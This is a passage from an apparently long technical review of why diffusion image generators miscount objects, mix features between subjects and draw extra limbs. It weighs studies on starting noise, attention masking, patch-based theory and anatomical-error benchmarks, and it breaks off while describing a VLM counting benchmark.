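Photographs with reliable counts are scarce, and most show only a few objects, so generators might miscount simply because they were trained on too few good examples. In October 2025, Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*. They pasted 1 to 50 line drawings of one kind of object, such as koalas or crocodiles, at random positions on a grey background, so every count was exact. They trained three open models on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 such pictures and prompted them for rabbits, which were not in the training sets. The table gives the mean absolute error between the requested and the actual number.

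| Model | Parameters | No extra training | 1,000 pictures | 5,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.5 billion | 17.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 billion | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 13.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Training on the first 1,000 pictures cut the error by about 70 percent, but training on 500,000 did no better. Exact-match accuracy stayed below 23 percent for every model and training set, even for kinds of objects that appeared in the training pictures. After training on 5,000 pictures, FLUX.1-dev drew the exact number 78 percent of the time for requests up to 10, 19 percent for 10 to 20, and less than 4 percent above 30.

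The team also used the models to count. They added noise to a picture of rabbits and had the model predict that noise under the prompt "A photo of k rabbits" for each k from 1 to 50. They took the k with the smallest prediction error as the model's count. Before the extra training, FLUX.1-dev's count was around 14 for most pictures with few rabbits and around 30 for most pictures with many. Training made the counts more precise, but mainly below 10.

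Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent in the architecture of diffusion models. Their experiment can't support so broad a claim, because it used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. At the rank used here, 16, the correction to a 3,000 by 3,000 weight matrix has 96,000 trainable numbers instead of nine million. Training also lasted at most 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each, or 640,000 in total, so a model with the largest set went through it little more than once. The results show that light fine-tuning on more pictures doesn't teach these models to count, but the experiment didn't test what a larger model would learn from pictures with more accurate counts in its original training.

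### Starting noises that favour a number

To find out what was setting the count instead of the prompt, Zhao and colleagues sampled 100 starting noises for the FLUX.1-dev model trained on 5,000 pictures. They combined each noise with the same 3,000 prompts, which covered 30 kinds of object and counts from 1 to 50, and generated 300,000 pictures.

When the prompts specified 30 to 50 objects, about half of the pictures generated from the same noise had object counts clustered around a few values, and these values changed with the noise. Objects generated from the same noise also appeared in nearly the same positions regardless of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues propose that the noise determines where objects can go, while the text mainly determines what appears there.

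This is good evidence about the model Zhao and colleagues tested, but that model had just been trained on pictures of randomly scattered objects. A caption such as "38 crocodiles" doesn't specify where the crocodiles are, so this kind of training does little to teach a model to take positions from the text. They found that the extra training strengthened the dependence on noise.

### Changing only the number word

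Yue and Vance ran a similar test in November 2026 on five open models without any extra training. They kept the object and the starting noise fixed and changed the number in prompts such as "a photo of twelve cribs". People who did not know the request then counted the objects in 3,088 of the images by clicking on each object. Two people counted each image, and a third settled any disagreement.

Exact-match accuracy is a poor measure for large requests. A generator that draws roughly the right number and one that ignores the number will both almost always miss. Average error can even favour the wrong one, since a generator that always draws 16 objects has a mean relative error of only 27 percent on requests from 12 to 30. Yue and Vance therefore measured whether a larger request produces more objects from the same noise:

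order = Pr[n(c′) > n(c) | n(c′) ≠ n(c)], for c < c′

Here n(c) is the number of objects drawn when the prompt asks for c. The order is the fraction of pairs of requests in which the larger request produces more objects, leaving out pairs with equal counts. Suppose requests for 12, 16 and 25 produce 9, 14 and 11 objects. The count rises from 12 to 16 and from 12 to 25 but falls from 16 to 25, so the order is 2/3. A generator that ignores the requested number scores 0.5 on average, and one that always draws more for a larger request scores 1.

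For comparison, the researchers simulated a rough estimator that multiplies the requested number by a random factor. When 20 objects are requested, about two thirds of the more precise version's results lie between 15 and 27. The table gives the order based on people's counts, with the 95 percent interval for the larger requests.

| Model | Order, requests 2–8 | Order, requests 12–25 | Exact, requests 12–30 |
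|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 (0.30–0.64) | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 (0.43–0.69) | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 (0.53–0.78) | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 (0.65–0.90) | 21% |
| Loose estimator | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | 5–7% |

All five models follow the requested number when it is small. For requests above ten, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically draws four to nine objects whatever the number, and FLUX.1-dev draws only one or two when the prompt asks for 30. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image follow the number up to 25 about as well as the loose estimator. This resembles people's approximate number sense. Even these two models stop following the number at 30. When Yue and Vance compared 30 with smaller requests, the order fell to 0.44 for FLUX.2 [klein] and 0.59 for Qwen-Image.

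The two better models are newer and use language models to encode the prompt, which may help, but they also differ from the others in training and size. The figures come from 16 kinds of object with one starting noise each, so small differences between models are uncertain. Order also depends on the kind of object. SDXL's rose from 0.65 to 0.78 on a set of objects chosen because they tend to appear separately.

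### When the layout stays but the count changes

The starting noise does not fix the number of objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, since changing the request while keeping the noise changes the count. Yue and Vance compared the effect of a new number with that of changes that should not affect the count. They measured the change in the count as the average of |Δ log(1 + n)|, where 0.5 corresponds roughly to going from 9 objects to 15 or 16. "Layout kept" is the correlation between small greyscale versions of the two pictures for the larger requests.

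| Change | Layout kept | Change in count, requests 2–8 | Change in count, requests 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| New starting noise | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| New fine detail in the noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When a prompt asks for a few objects, changing the requested number affects how many appear far more than any other change does. When it asks for many, replacing "twelve" with "thirty" has about the same effect as replacing "twelve" with "12". SAM 3 made these counts, and it undercounts crowds. But people who counted a smaller set of images also found that, for large requests, changing the number had no more effect than changing the noise or writing the number in digits.

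For the last row, the researchers kept the noise structure coarser than about an eighth of the picture's width and replaced the finer structure. The composition stayed much the same, but the object count in a large crowd changed about two thirds as much as it did with a new number. Fine details in the noise may determine whether one area of a crowded picture becomes one object or two.

Yue and Vance confirm that the starting noise shapes the layout, but not that it determines the count. Zhao and colleagues' result may hold for their fine-tuned model but not for the original models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large number in the prompt affects the picture but doesn't reliably raise or lower the count.

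Information about the requested number reaches the denoising network. A simple probe on one of the model's text encodings correctly ranked large numbers missing from the probe's training data relative to others 89 percent of the time. The researchers tried several ways to strengthen the number's effect. Exaggerating the difference between two requests during the early steps did not help. Adding the difference between "four" and "two" to a request for twelve objects should have increased the count, but it reduced the typical number of objects from eight to four.

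Fine-tuning on 1,653 of the model's own pictures with known counts did not help with large numbers either, at least when people counted the objects. A control version, trained on the same pictures with the numbers shuffled, drew 33 to 36 objects for every requested number from 12 to 25. The model can therefore draw many objects, but it has not learned to match how many it draws to the number requested. Most of these internal tests covered only this model, so they don't explain the errors of FLUX.2 [klein] or Qwen-Image.

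### Objects that land in the same place

A generator can also draw too few objects because several of them end up in the same place and merge. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose a picture has room for M distinguishable objects in M regions, and the generator assigns each of n objects to a region at random, without regard to the others. Objects in the same region merge into one. A given region stays empty only if all n objects miss it, which has probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. The expected shortfall is therefore

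n − M·[1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

With 100 regions, this gives the following results.

| Objects requested | Expected shortfall | Chance that none merge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 63% |
| 13 | 0.75 | 44% |
| 20 | 1.79 | 13% |
| 40 | 6.90 | About 0.01% |

Doubling the number of objects requested roughly quadruples the shortfall because any two objects can merge, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, and each pair has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a region. For n objects and M regions, the expected number of pairs that share a region is n(n − 1)/2M, which slightly overstates the shortfall because it counts some merged objects more than once.

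Coordinating where objects go reduces the shortfall. If each object goes to a free region with probability λ and to a random one otherwise, the shortfall shrinks to roughly 1 − λ times its original size, provided most regions are empty. With λ = 0.8, the expected shortfall for 40 objects is about 1.5 instead of 6.9. The model therefore predicts better counts for regular arrangements.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested this prediction with prompts from their August 2026 benchmark, which covers counts from 1 to 100 and 1,600 object categories. Their score is roughly one minus the relative error. Prompts for a grid averaged 0.45, compared with 0.32 for random arrangements and 0.31 for objects in a scene. This matches the prediction, but objects in a grid may also be larger, overlap less and stand on simpler backgrounds, which would make them easier for the scoring program to detect.

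The collision model leaves out several known errors. It can't produce too many objects, yet China National Radio's article includes a box of 15 eggs generated from a request for 13. It also ignores swaps between categories and any learned preference for familiar numbers, such as a dozen eggs. It predicts that a larger request always gives a larger expected count, so it can't explain why FLUX.1-dev drew fewer objects when asked for 30 than when asked for 12. Nobody has measured M for a real generator. The 44 percent chance for 13 objects happens to equal four out of nine, but another choice of M would give a different figure.

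Scores on the benchmark fall sharply as the requested number rises. CountGen, a method designed to control the number of objects, scored 0.69 on single-category prompts for up to 25 objects and 0.13 for 76 to 100. Five commercial systems all scored below 0.75 for up to 25 objects and no higher than 0.16 for 76 to 100. The decline also appears with a simpler scoring rule, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret. The main rule adds up the detectors' confidence, so ten perfectly drawn objects, each detected with 80 percent confidence, count as eight. Half of the prompts also ask for flaws such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". Human annotators agreed well on pictures with up to 25 requested objects, less well up to 50, and poorly above 75.

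### Giving the generator a layout

If the network can't work out positions for a large number of objects, a separate program can choose them first. Zhao and colleagues chose a box for each requested object, marked it by changing the starting noise inside it, and trained FLUX.1-dev on the marked noise. The table gives the percentage of pictures with exactly the requested number of line drawings.

| Method | Up to 10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Over 30 | All |
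|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 77.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| Prompt lists every object | 83.3 | 30.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 25.8 |
| Smooth bump added at each position | 86.7 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 12.4 | 39.2 |
| Same noise pattern in every box | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Noise in every box reduced to a tenth | 87.8 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 85.3 |

The gain from 20.0 to 85.3 percent shows that the model can draw dozens of separate objects when given their positions. It has not learned to work out those positions from the number; a program placed the boxes. Listing each object in the prompt helped much less. On more natural pictures with two to six objects, the best kind of marked noise raised accuracy from 74.8 to 86.3 percent.

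Yue and Vance obtained a similar effect without retraining. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate an image of a few objects. They then cut one object out and copied it into a grid of the requested size, mixed the grid with noise up to t = 0.909, and ran the model's remaining 31 steps with the ordinary prompt. People counted the right number of objects in 59 percent of the results, compared with 4 percent when the model got only the prompt. Two models that accept boxes as input, GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, reached 46 and 68 percent with the same grids.

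By SAM 3's counts, grids of the object itself gave the right number 52 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for grids of plain ellipses in the object's average colour. Once the grid was in place, a conflicting number in the prompt had almost no effect, but changing the object word usually changed the objects while keeping their positions. By then, the steps in which number words normally take effect were nearly over, so the test did not compare the grid and the number word on equal terms. The method also lowered the pictures' scores on an automatic measure of human preference.

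Ordinary users can usually give a layout only in words. Science and Technology Daily suggests asking for 13 eggs in three rows of five, four and four, and China National Radio suggests asking for eggs scattered on a table to avoid the usual egg box. Naming the rows and columns barely helped Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When asked for 12, 20 or 30 objects, it produced the exact number in at most 6.9 percent of pictures. The advice may work better with newer systems that follow detailed prompts more closely, but the generator must still be able to put exactly five eggs in a row.

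### Commercial generators and repeated tries

Wang estimates that mainstream generators draw the right number in 30 to 50 percent of first tries when the prompt asks for more than ten objects of one kind. He cites public industry tests but doesn't name them. The range is consistent with the four successes out of nine for the eggs, and it is well above Qwen-Image's 21 percent for requests of 12 to 30 objects.

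Older results are weak evidence about OpenAI's current systems. In Zhao and colleagues' hand-counted test of GPT-4o's image generator from 2025, accuracy was 100 percent for up to three objects, between 55 and 65 percent for six to nine, and 12.5 percent for ten. Wadhwa and colleagues collected NumBench's OpenAI pictures even earlier, in January and February 2025, when ChatGPT used DALL-E 3. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), the system released in April 2026 has a thinking mode that uses reasoning and tools to make an image. A newer version followed in September (Willison, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026).

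A system with access to tools could count the objects in its own picture and try again if the number is wrong. Li Bohan of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics recommends this in the China National Radio article. If a generator succeeds on 40 percent of tries and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five pictures is correct is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. Retrying helps much less when the generator almost never succeeds. Choosing the best of four pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gave the exact number at most 6.2 percent of the time.

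The loop also needs a reliable counter. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) tested one candidate, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B, on 1,140 Qwen-Image pictures whose objects people had already counted. For each picture, the model answered about five yes-or-no questions, each proposing a different number. It answered 97 percent of the questions correctly, but it accepted the right number and no other for only 90 percent of the pictures. The correct answer to most questions was "no", and one wrong answer was enough to fail a picture. Reliability also varied by object. The model made no mistakes on pictures of chairs and traffic lights, but it was right on only 63 percent of the dresser-front pictures, and it accepted a single wrong number and no other for 24 percent of the clover pictures.

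## Why generated objects fuse and bodies gain limbs

An image generator can draw the requested number of objects and still mix up their features. Asked for a kitten and a puppy, it may give the puppy a kitten's ears. It may also combine the two into one animal, or draw a person with a third leg or a sixth finger on one hand. The mix-ups between objects come largely from attention, the operation through which parts of a picture exchange information. Extra limbs are harder to explain, and the two main accounts both rest on experiments with small models.

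### How features leak between objects

Diffusion models use attention in two ways. In cross-attention, each position in the unfinished picture takes in information from the words of the prompt. In self-attention, it takes in information from other positions in the picture. Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Be Yourself*, describe both with the same formula:

A = softmax(QKᵀ), output = AV

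Q contains a query for each position. K and V contain keys and values, which come from the words in cross-attention and from the picture itself in self-attention. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1.

If a position on the puppy scores 2.0 with "puppy" and 1.5 with "kitten", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. More than a third of the information added at this position then describes a kitten. If the scores were 4 and 0, the kitten's share would be only 2 percent. Similar objects tend to have similar queries, which makes close scores more likely.

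Dahary and colleagues looked for this in Stable Diffusion. They generated a kitten and a puppy in separate pictures and found that the two animals' queries overlapped only slightly. When both animals were in one picture, the queries mixed, and the puppy got raised ears and a triangular nose. A squirrel drawn beside a hamster lost its distinctive ears and got pink feet.

Self-attention is a second cause of fusion. In a picture of a crab and a frog, positions on one animal's eye or leg attended to the same body part on the other, and both animals came out crab-coloured with a frog's toe pads. This can also happen between objects of different kinds. The queries of a lizard and a fruit overlapped only in the network's highest-resolution layer, which handles fine texture, and their textures looked surprisingly alike.

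*Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) found that in pictures with two subjects, self-attention from each subject was about 13 percent stronger to a patch of the other subject than to a patch of background. With three subjects, the difference was 36 percent. This alone doesn't prove that self-attention causes fusion, since two animals resemble each other more than either resembles a lawn. Some copying between patches is also useful, because it helps the model keep lighting and texture consistent across a picture.

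### Repairs that steer attention

An early repair, *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), dealt mainly with objects that the generator leaves out. It changes the unfinished picture during the denoising steps so that every object word has a strong effect somewhere. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024) gives its loss as

L = max over s of (1 − max(A_s))

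where A_s is a slightly blurred map of the attention that each position pays to the word s. If the highest value is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the two terms are 0.2 and 0.7. The loss is 0.7, so the program changes the picture to strengthen the dog. This can also help with colours, because a model that leaves out the blue cat has nowhere correct to put the blue. But the loss requires only one strong position per word, and it does nothing to stop two similar animals from copying each other through self-attention.

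Dahary and colleagues block the copying directly. Their method, Bounded Attention, needs a box for each object and adds a mask M to the scores:

A = softmax(QKᵀ + M)

M is 0 where information may flow and −∞ where it may not. In the example above, masking "kitten" changes the puppy's weights from 0.62 and 0.38 to 1 and 0. The method masks both kinds of attention because leakage through one reinforces leakage through the other. In the early steps, it also moves each object towards its box. It needs no training, and it produced scenes such as three ginger kittens with two grey ones.

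The boxes alone can't explain the improvement. Dahary and colleagues compared their method with Layout Guidance, which also gives each object a place but doesn't mask attention. With Layout Guidance, the crab and the frog still shared features, and some images had new errors, such as a puppy without a face. This is good evidence that leakage through attention causes the mix-ups, although it comes from selected examples with two older models, Stable Diffusion and SDXL.

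Most recent generators are transformers, and they have the same weakness. According to *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026), transformer generators still connect words to regions mainly through cross-attention. *Hierarchical Concept-to-Appearance Guidance for Multi-Subject Image Generation* (2026) shows the weakness in a transformer that combines people from several reference photographs. With ordinary attention, one person's name drew on all the photographs, but adding a mask made it draw mainly on the right person's face and improved the likeness.

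Using masks requires knowing where each object belongs, so other methods try to train the separation into the model. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains the model on pairs of better and worse pictures, with extra weight on the relevant regions. It reports significant gains for SDXL in matching colours, shapes and textures to objects.

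### Attribute binding in current generators

Scores for attribute binding depend heavily on the grading setup. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Qwen-Image scores 79.6, Nano Banana 77.9 and GPT-Image-1 75.9 for prompts that specify several attributes. Qwen-Image scored 91.0 under the paper's own grading setup. That 11-point difference is about three times the gap between the best and worst of the three models, so the leaderboard ranking is weak evidence of which model binds attributes best.

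In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators ranked two of these models in the opposite order. They rated how well pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and GPT Image 1 scored 5.48 and Qwen-Image 3.04. Newer models scored much higher, with 8.96 for GPT Image 2 and 8.76 for Nano Banana 2. These ratings cover everything in the prompt, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from better binding.

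The best systems still fail on very hard prompts. On the *GenOlympiad* test (October 2026), Nano Banana Pro led the image models with a strict score of 23.9, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 reached 33.0. The same image model could evidently draw much of what it had failed to infer from the original prompts. The test includes text, symbols and physics, and it too gives no separate score for binding.

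### Bodies assembled from local patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) traces errors such as six-fingered hands to networks that process each part of a picture without information about the whole. Attention between separate objects doesn't explain these errors, because they occur within a single object.

A diffusion model learns to estimate the clean picture behind a noisy one. The best possible estimate is an average of all the training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy one. As the noisy picture gets closer to one training picture, that picture's weight grows, until the process ends in an exact copy. A model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data.

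Convolutional networks can't learn the task perfectly, because each output pixel depends only on a limited window of pixels around it. They also treat every location alike, apart from effects near the picture's edge. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate that a network can make under these limits. If the program shrinks a clean picture by a factor a and adds noise with variance 1 − a², the estimate for one pixel is

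x̂ = Σ w_p · c_p, with w_p ∝ exp(−‖u − a·p‖² / 2(1 − a²))

Here u is the noisy window around the pixel, p runs over all windows of that size in the training pictures, and c_p is the central pixel of p. Each pixel's value moves towards those of the central pixels in the training windows that best match its surroundings. Pixels far apart can follow different training pictures, so the generated image is a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbours.

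Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one black picture and one white one. With 3-by-3 windows, the finished picture can be any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. White stripes two pixels wide on a black background meet this condition, since six of the nine pixels in each window match the central one. They meet it whether there are five stripes or six, because no window is large enough to contain them all, and the same would be true of fingers.

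To test the theory, the researchers trained convolutional networks without attention on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They then gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the results. For the best network on each set, the formula typically accounted for 94 to 96 percent of the variation between pixels. The researchers had to fit one setting, the size of the window, which shrinks as denoising proceeds. It was less than about five pixels wide for roughly the last third of denoising.

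The networks trained on clothes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same errors from the same noise. This is strong evidence that the theory holds for these networks, because it predicts individual mistakes and not just that mistakes occur.

The theory carries over only partly to large generators, in which self-attention lets distant parts of a picture affect each other at every step. Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula unchanged to a small network with self-attention. It accounted for 77 percent of the variation, compared with 48 percent for a formula that copies whole training pictures. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the patch mosaic. A large transformer could still learn to rely mainly on nearby positions when it draws fine detail, and so make the same errors, but the experiments didn't test this.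 A later paper, *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), also presents the theory as one about convolutional networks.

### Pictures that fall between the training examples

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. Training data often form separate clusters, or modes, with nothing in between. A diffusion model has to switch abruptly between modes, but neural networks tend to learn smooth functions.

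Their simplest experiment uses single numbers instead of pictures. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Near the end of denoising, a value of 1.45 should move to 1, and 1.55 should move to 2. The network had learned a gradual slope instead of this jump, so some values got stuck between clusters, where the training data contained no numbers. These in-between numbers became rarer with more training data, with more denoising steps, or when the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4. They disappeared when the researchers replaced the network with the exact mathematical function, which shows that the gradual slope caused them.

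The next experiment used pictures with three columns. The first could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two shapes of the same kind, but about 5 percent of the generated ones did. Aithal and colleagues mapped the network's internal activations. The pictures with two squares fell between two groups of ordinary pictures, which had the square in different positions. They conclude that the model interpolates between internal representations, not between pixels. The evidence is weaker here, because the map reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances.

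Finally, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands from 190 people, all against a white background. Some of the generated hands had six to eight fingers. Of 130 that they labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few. The hands in the training photographs were large and in plain view, so these errors can't be fully explained by the common view that models draw bad hands because hands in training photographs are often small or partly hidden.

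However, the experiment doesn't show that interpolation produced the extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues argue by analogy with the two squares and present interpolation only as a hypothesis for large generators. A network that processes only local patches would also make this mistake. If that narrow view is the cause, self-attention across the whole picture should reduce the errors. More data or more denoising steps should help if the cause is smoothing, but a network that processes the whole picture can still fail.

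Their work also led to a filter that catches faulty pictures by checking whether the model's estimate of the finished picture keeps changing late in the process, when it should have settled. The filter removed 80 percent of the faulty hands and kept 81 percent of the others. On the labelled hands, that would cut the share with the wrong number of fingers from about 31 to 10 percent.

### How often anatomical errors occur

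*Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sorts anatomical errors into four types: extra parts, missing parts, deformed parts, and parts that fuse with each other or with an object. For its dataset, Distortion-5K, three annotators outlined the errors in each of 4,700 generated images. A pixel counted as distorted if at least two of them had marked it. An odd pose did not count as an error if a person could adopt it, and annotators could try the pose themselves when in doubt. They did not agree on a type for a third of the distorted regions.

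The team trained a detector on these labels and used it to check pictures from four generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev, Recraft v3 and Hunyuan Image. It found distortions in about half of them. An expert who reviewed 50 pictures from each generator judged nearly 80 percent of the detector's results correct. With about 20 percent wrong, the true rate could be roughly 30 to 70 percent, depending on whether the mistakes were false alarms or misses.

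False alarms seem more likely. The detector caught 94.5 percent of the distorted images in its own test set, and 83 percent of the images it flagged were distorted. If 72 percent of the test images were distorted, as in the full dataset, it also flagged about half of the normal ones. The true rate for the four generators may therefore be well below one half.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, had people judge the pictures. Their benchmark, HAF-Bench, has 500 prompts divided equally among individual body parts, hand gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and whole-body poses. They also used Gemini 3 Pro as an automatic judge, which agreed with people 82 percent of the time. The results for a second set of prompts, Human-Art, come from automatic judging only.

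| Generator | Prompts | Judge | Images with anatomical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | HAF-Bench | People | 97.5% |
| SDXL | HAF-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HAF-Bench | People | 45.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HAF-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human-Art | Automatic | 22.3% |

FLUX.1-dev's error rate on Human-Art is about half its rate on HAF-Bench, so an error rate means little unless you know which prompts were used. Both generators date from before 2025, and the table doesn't cover newer ones.

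### Training on small, local mistakes

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors through preference training, which shows a model pairs of pictures and trains it to favour the better one. The two pictures usually differ in many ways, so the pair doesn't isolate the hands as the reason for the preference. Li and colleagues started with a generated picture that people had checked for correct anatomy and damaged one part of it, either by repainting that region or by altering the skeleton that guides the pose. Human screeners kept 10,652 of about 25,000 pairs.

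For each pair, they measure how far the model has come to favour the good picture:

δ = [L(bad) − L(good)] − [L₀(bad) − L₀(good)]

L is the model's error when it denoises a picture, and L₀ is its error before training. Mistakes in the damaged region count 11 times as much as mistakes elsewhere. If the original model's error was 0.50 on both pictures and training lowers it to 0.49 on the good one only, δ is 0.01. Standard preference training keeps increasing δ, which can harm the picture as a whole. Li and colleagues instead minimise (δ − τ)², with τ set to 0.01 for FLUX.1-dev, so training stops increasing δ once it reaches τ.

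According to the human judges, this reduced the share of FLUX.1-dev pictures with errors from 45.2 to 26.8 percent, and of SDXL pictures from 97.5 to 85.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from the local pairs. With standard training, and scored by the automatic judge, pairs of independently generated pictures left FLUX.1-dev's error rate almost unchanged, at 41.5 percent. The same number of local pairs reduced it to 29.3 percent but lowered general picture quality. The full method restored the quality without losing the reduction in errors.

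The training did not change FLUX.1-dev's architecture, which means many of the model's errors could be avoided without redesigning it. However, when the original model badly mangles a body, the trained model often improves it without fully repairing it. The trained model also sometimes draws a realistic hand making the wrong gesture, for example when the prompt asks for someone counting to five.

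### Whether vision-language models spot the errors

A VLM could filter out a generator's bad pictures if it could recognise them. However, VLMs often report the usual number of legs on an altered animal, and they have similar trouble with generated people. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on five collections of generated pictures. Without special preparation, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 43.5 percent of the pictures that had anatomical errors, and GPT-4o detected only 13.5 percent.

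Burgess and colleagues then built a system that checks for each type of error separately, zooms in on the relevant region, shows the VLM labelled examples, and searches for better instructions. Automatically written instructions tended to restrict the model to reporting errors with high confidence, but less cautious instructions worked better. With this system, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 90.6 percent of the faulty pictures, and its F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.82.

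The gain is less impressive than it looks because much of it comes from flagging more pictures as faulty. About two thirds of the pictures in these collections have errors, so a program that flagged every picture would already score about 0.81. Given that share, the reported precision implies that the system wrongly flagged around 60 percent of the good pictures, up from about 20 percent before. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Ten people who checked hands in 600 pictures agreed only moderately well, and their majority vote missed 38 percent of the hands labelled as faulty.

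*SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses only obvious flaws, which people recognised every time. The test includes 475 flawed pictures, with defects such as malformed hands and impossible reflections, and 356 real photographs. For each flawed picture, the models had to report whether there was a flaw, name the affected part, choose the box around it and pick the right description.

| Model | Flawed pictures flagged | Real photographs wrongly flagged | All four answers right on flawed pictures |
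|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected almost every flaw but also reported flaws in half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed nearly every flaw. The smaller Flash Lite best balanced the two kinds of error and could serve as a rough filter. It would be much less useful for guiding repairs, because it got at least one of the four answers wrong on two thirds of the flawed pictures. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

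### What newer generators still get wrong

Vargas tried out Meta Muse, Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0 for the technology site Digital Trends and concluded that the obvious failures were fading (*AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, July 2026). That fits the high ratings in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, where annotators rated GPT Image 2 at 8.80 out of 10 for real-world fidelity. But a casual test can easily miss fairly common errors. If one picture in ten has a bad hand, a set of ten has a 35 percent chance of containing no bad hands.

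Image generators still make these errors. Most of the flawed pictures in the test by Zhang and colleagues came from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein]. The flaws include wrong numbers of fingers or teeth, parts that merge or separate, and bodies with implausible proportions. They also show a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 that looks convincing as a whole but has clear flaws in several places. These examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the team picked the flawed pictures by hand from about 13,000.

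There is even less evidence about particular poses. Hand defects are the most common type in the collections that Burgess and colleagues used. Li and colleagues chose gestures, self-contact and contact with objects as difficult cases, but they don't report separate rates for them. FLUX.1-dev made far fewer errors on their Human-Art prompts, which include acrobatics and dance, than on their HAF-Bench prompts, many of which involve hands and contact. Fingers that touch or hold something may therefore be harder to draw than an unusual pose of the whole body. The comparison is rough, since hands may also be smaller in the Human-Art pictures, and HAF-Bench's automatic judge was instructed to ignore minor flaws and heavily hidden parts.

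## Whether larger models and longer reasoning remove the failures

Image generators draw better hands than they did in 2024, and VLMs can count more objects. Whether the remaining errors will disappear depends on what causes them.

The failures may occur because models are too small or were trained on too few suitable examples. If so, errors should keep falling as developers build larger models or add the right training data, without changing the design. A second possibility is that the architecture can't represent the answer. Errors should then persist above some number of objects however the model is trained, and probes shouldn't find the right count inside the network. Finally, a model may represent the objects well enough but lack a procedure for going through them. It should then improve when it works in steps or uses a tool, even if nothing else changes.

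### Size and reasoning in HoloCount

Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026), in *HoloCount*, tested more than 20 VLMs on 2,480 counting questions, which they divided into 20 subsets:

- Six subsets cover all objects of one kind, or only those with a certain colour, material, size, action or other attribute.
- Seven require a further step. In three, the model counts only within a region, given by a drawn box, by coordinates or by a direction such as "bottom left". The other four ask for the difference between two groups, their total, everything except one group, or the number of different kinds.
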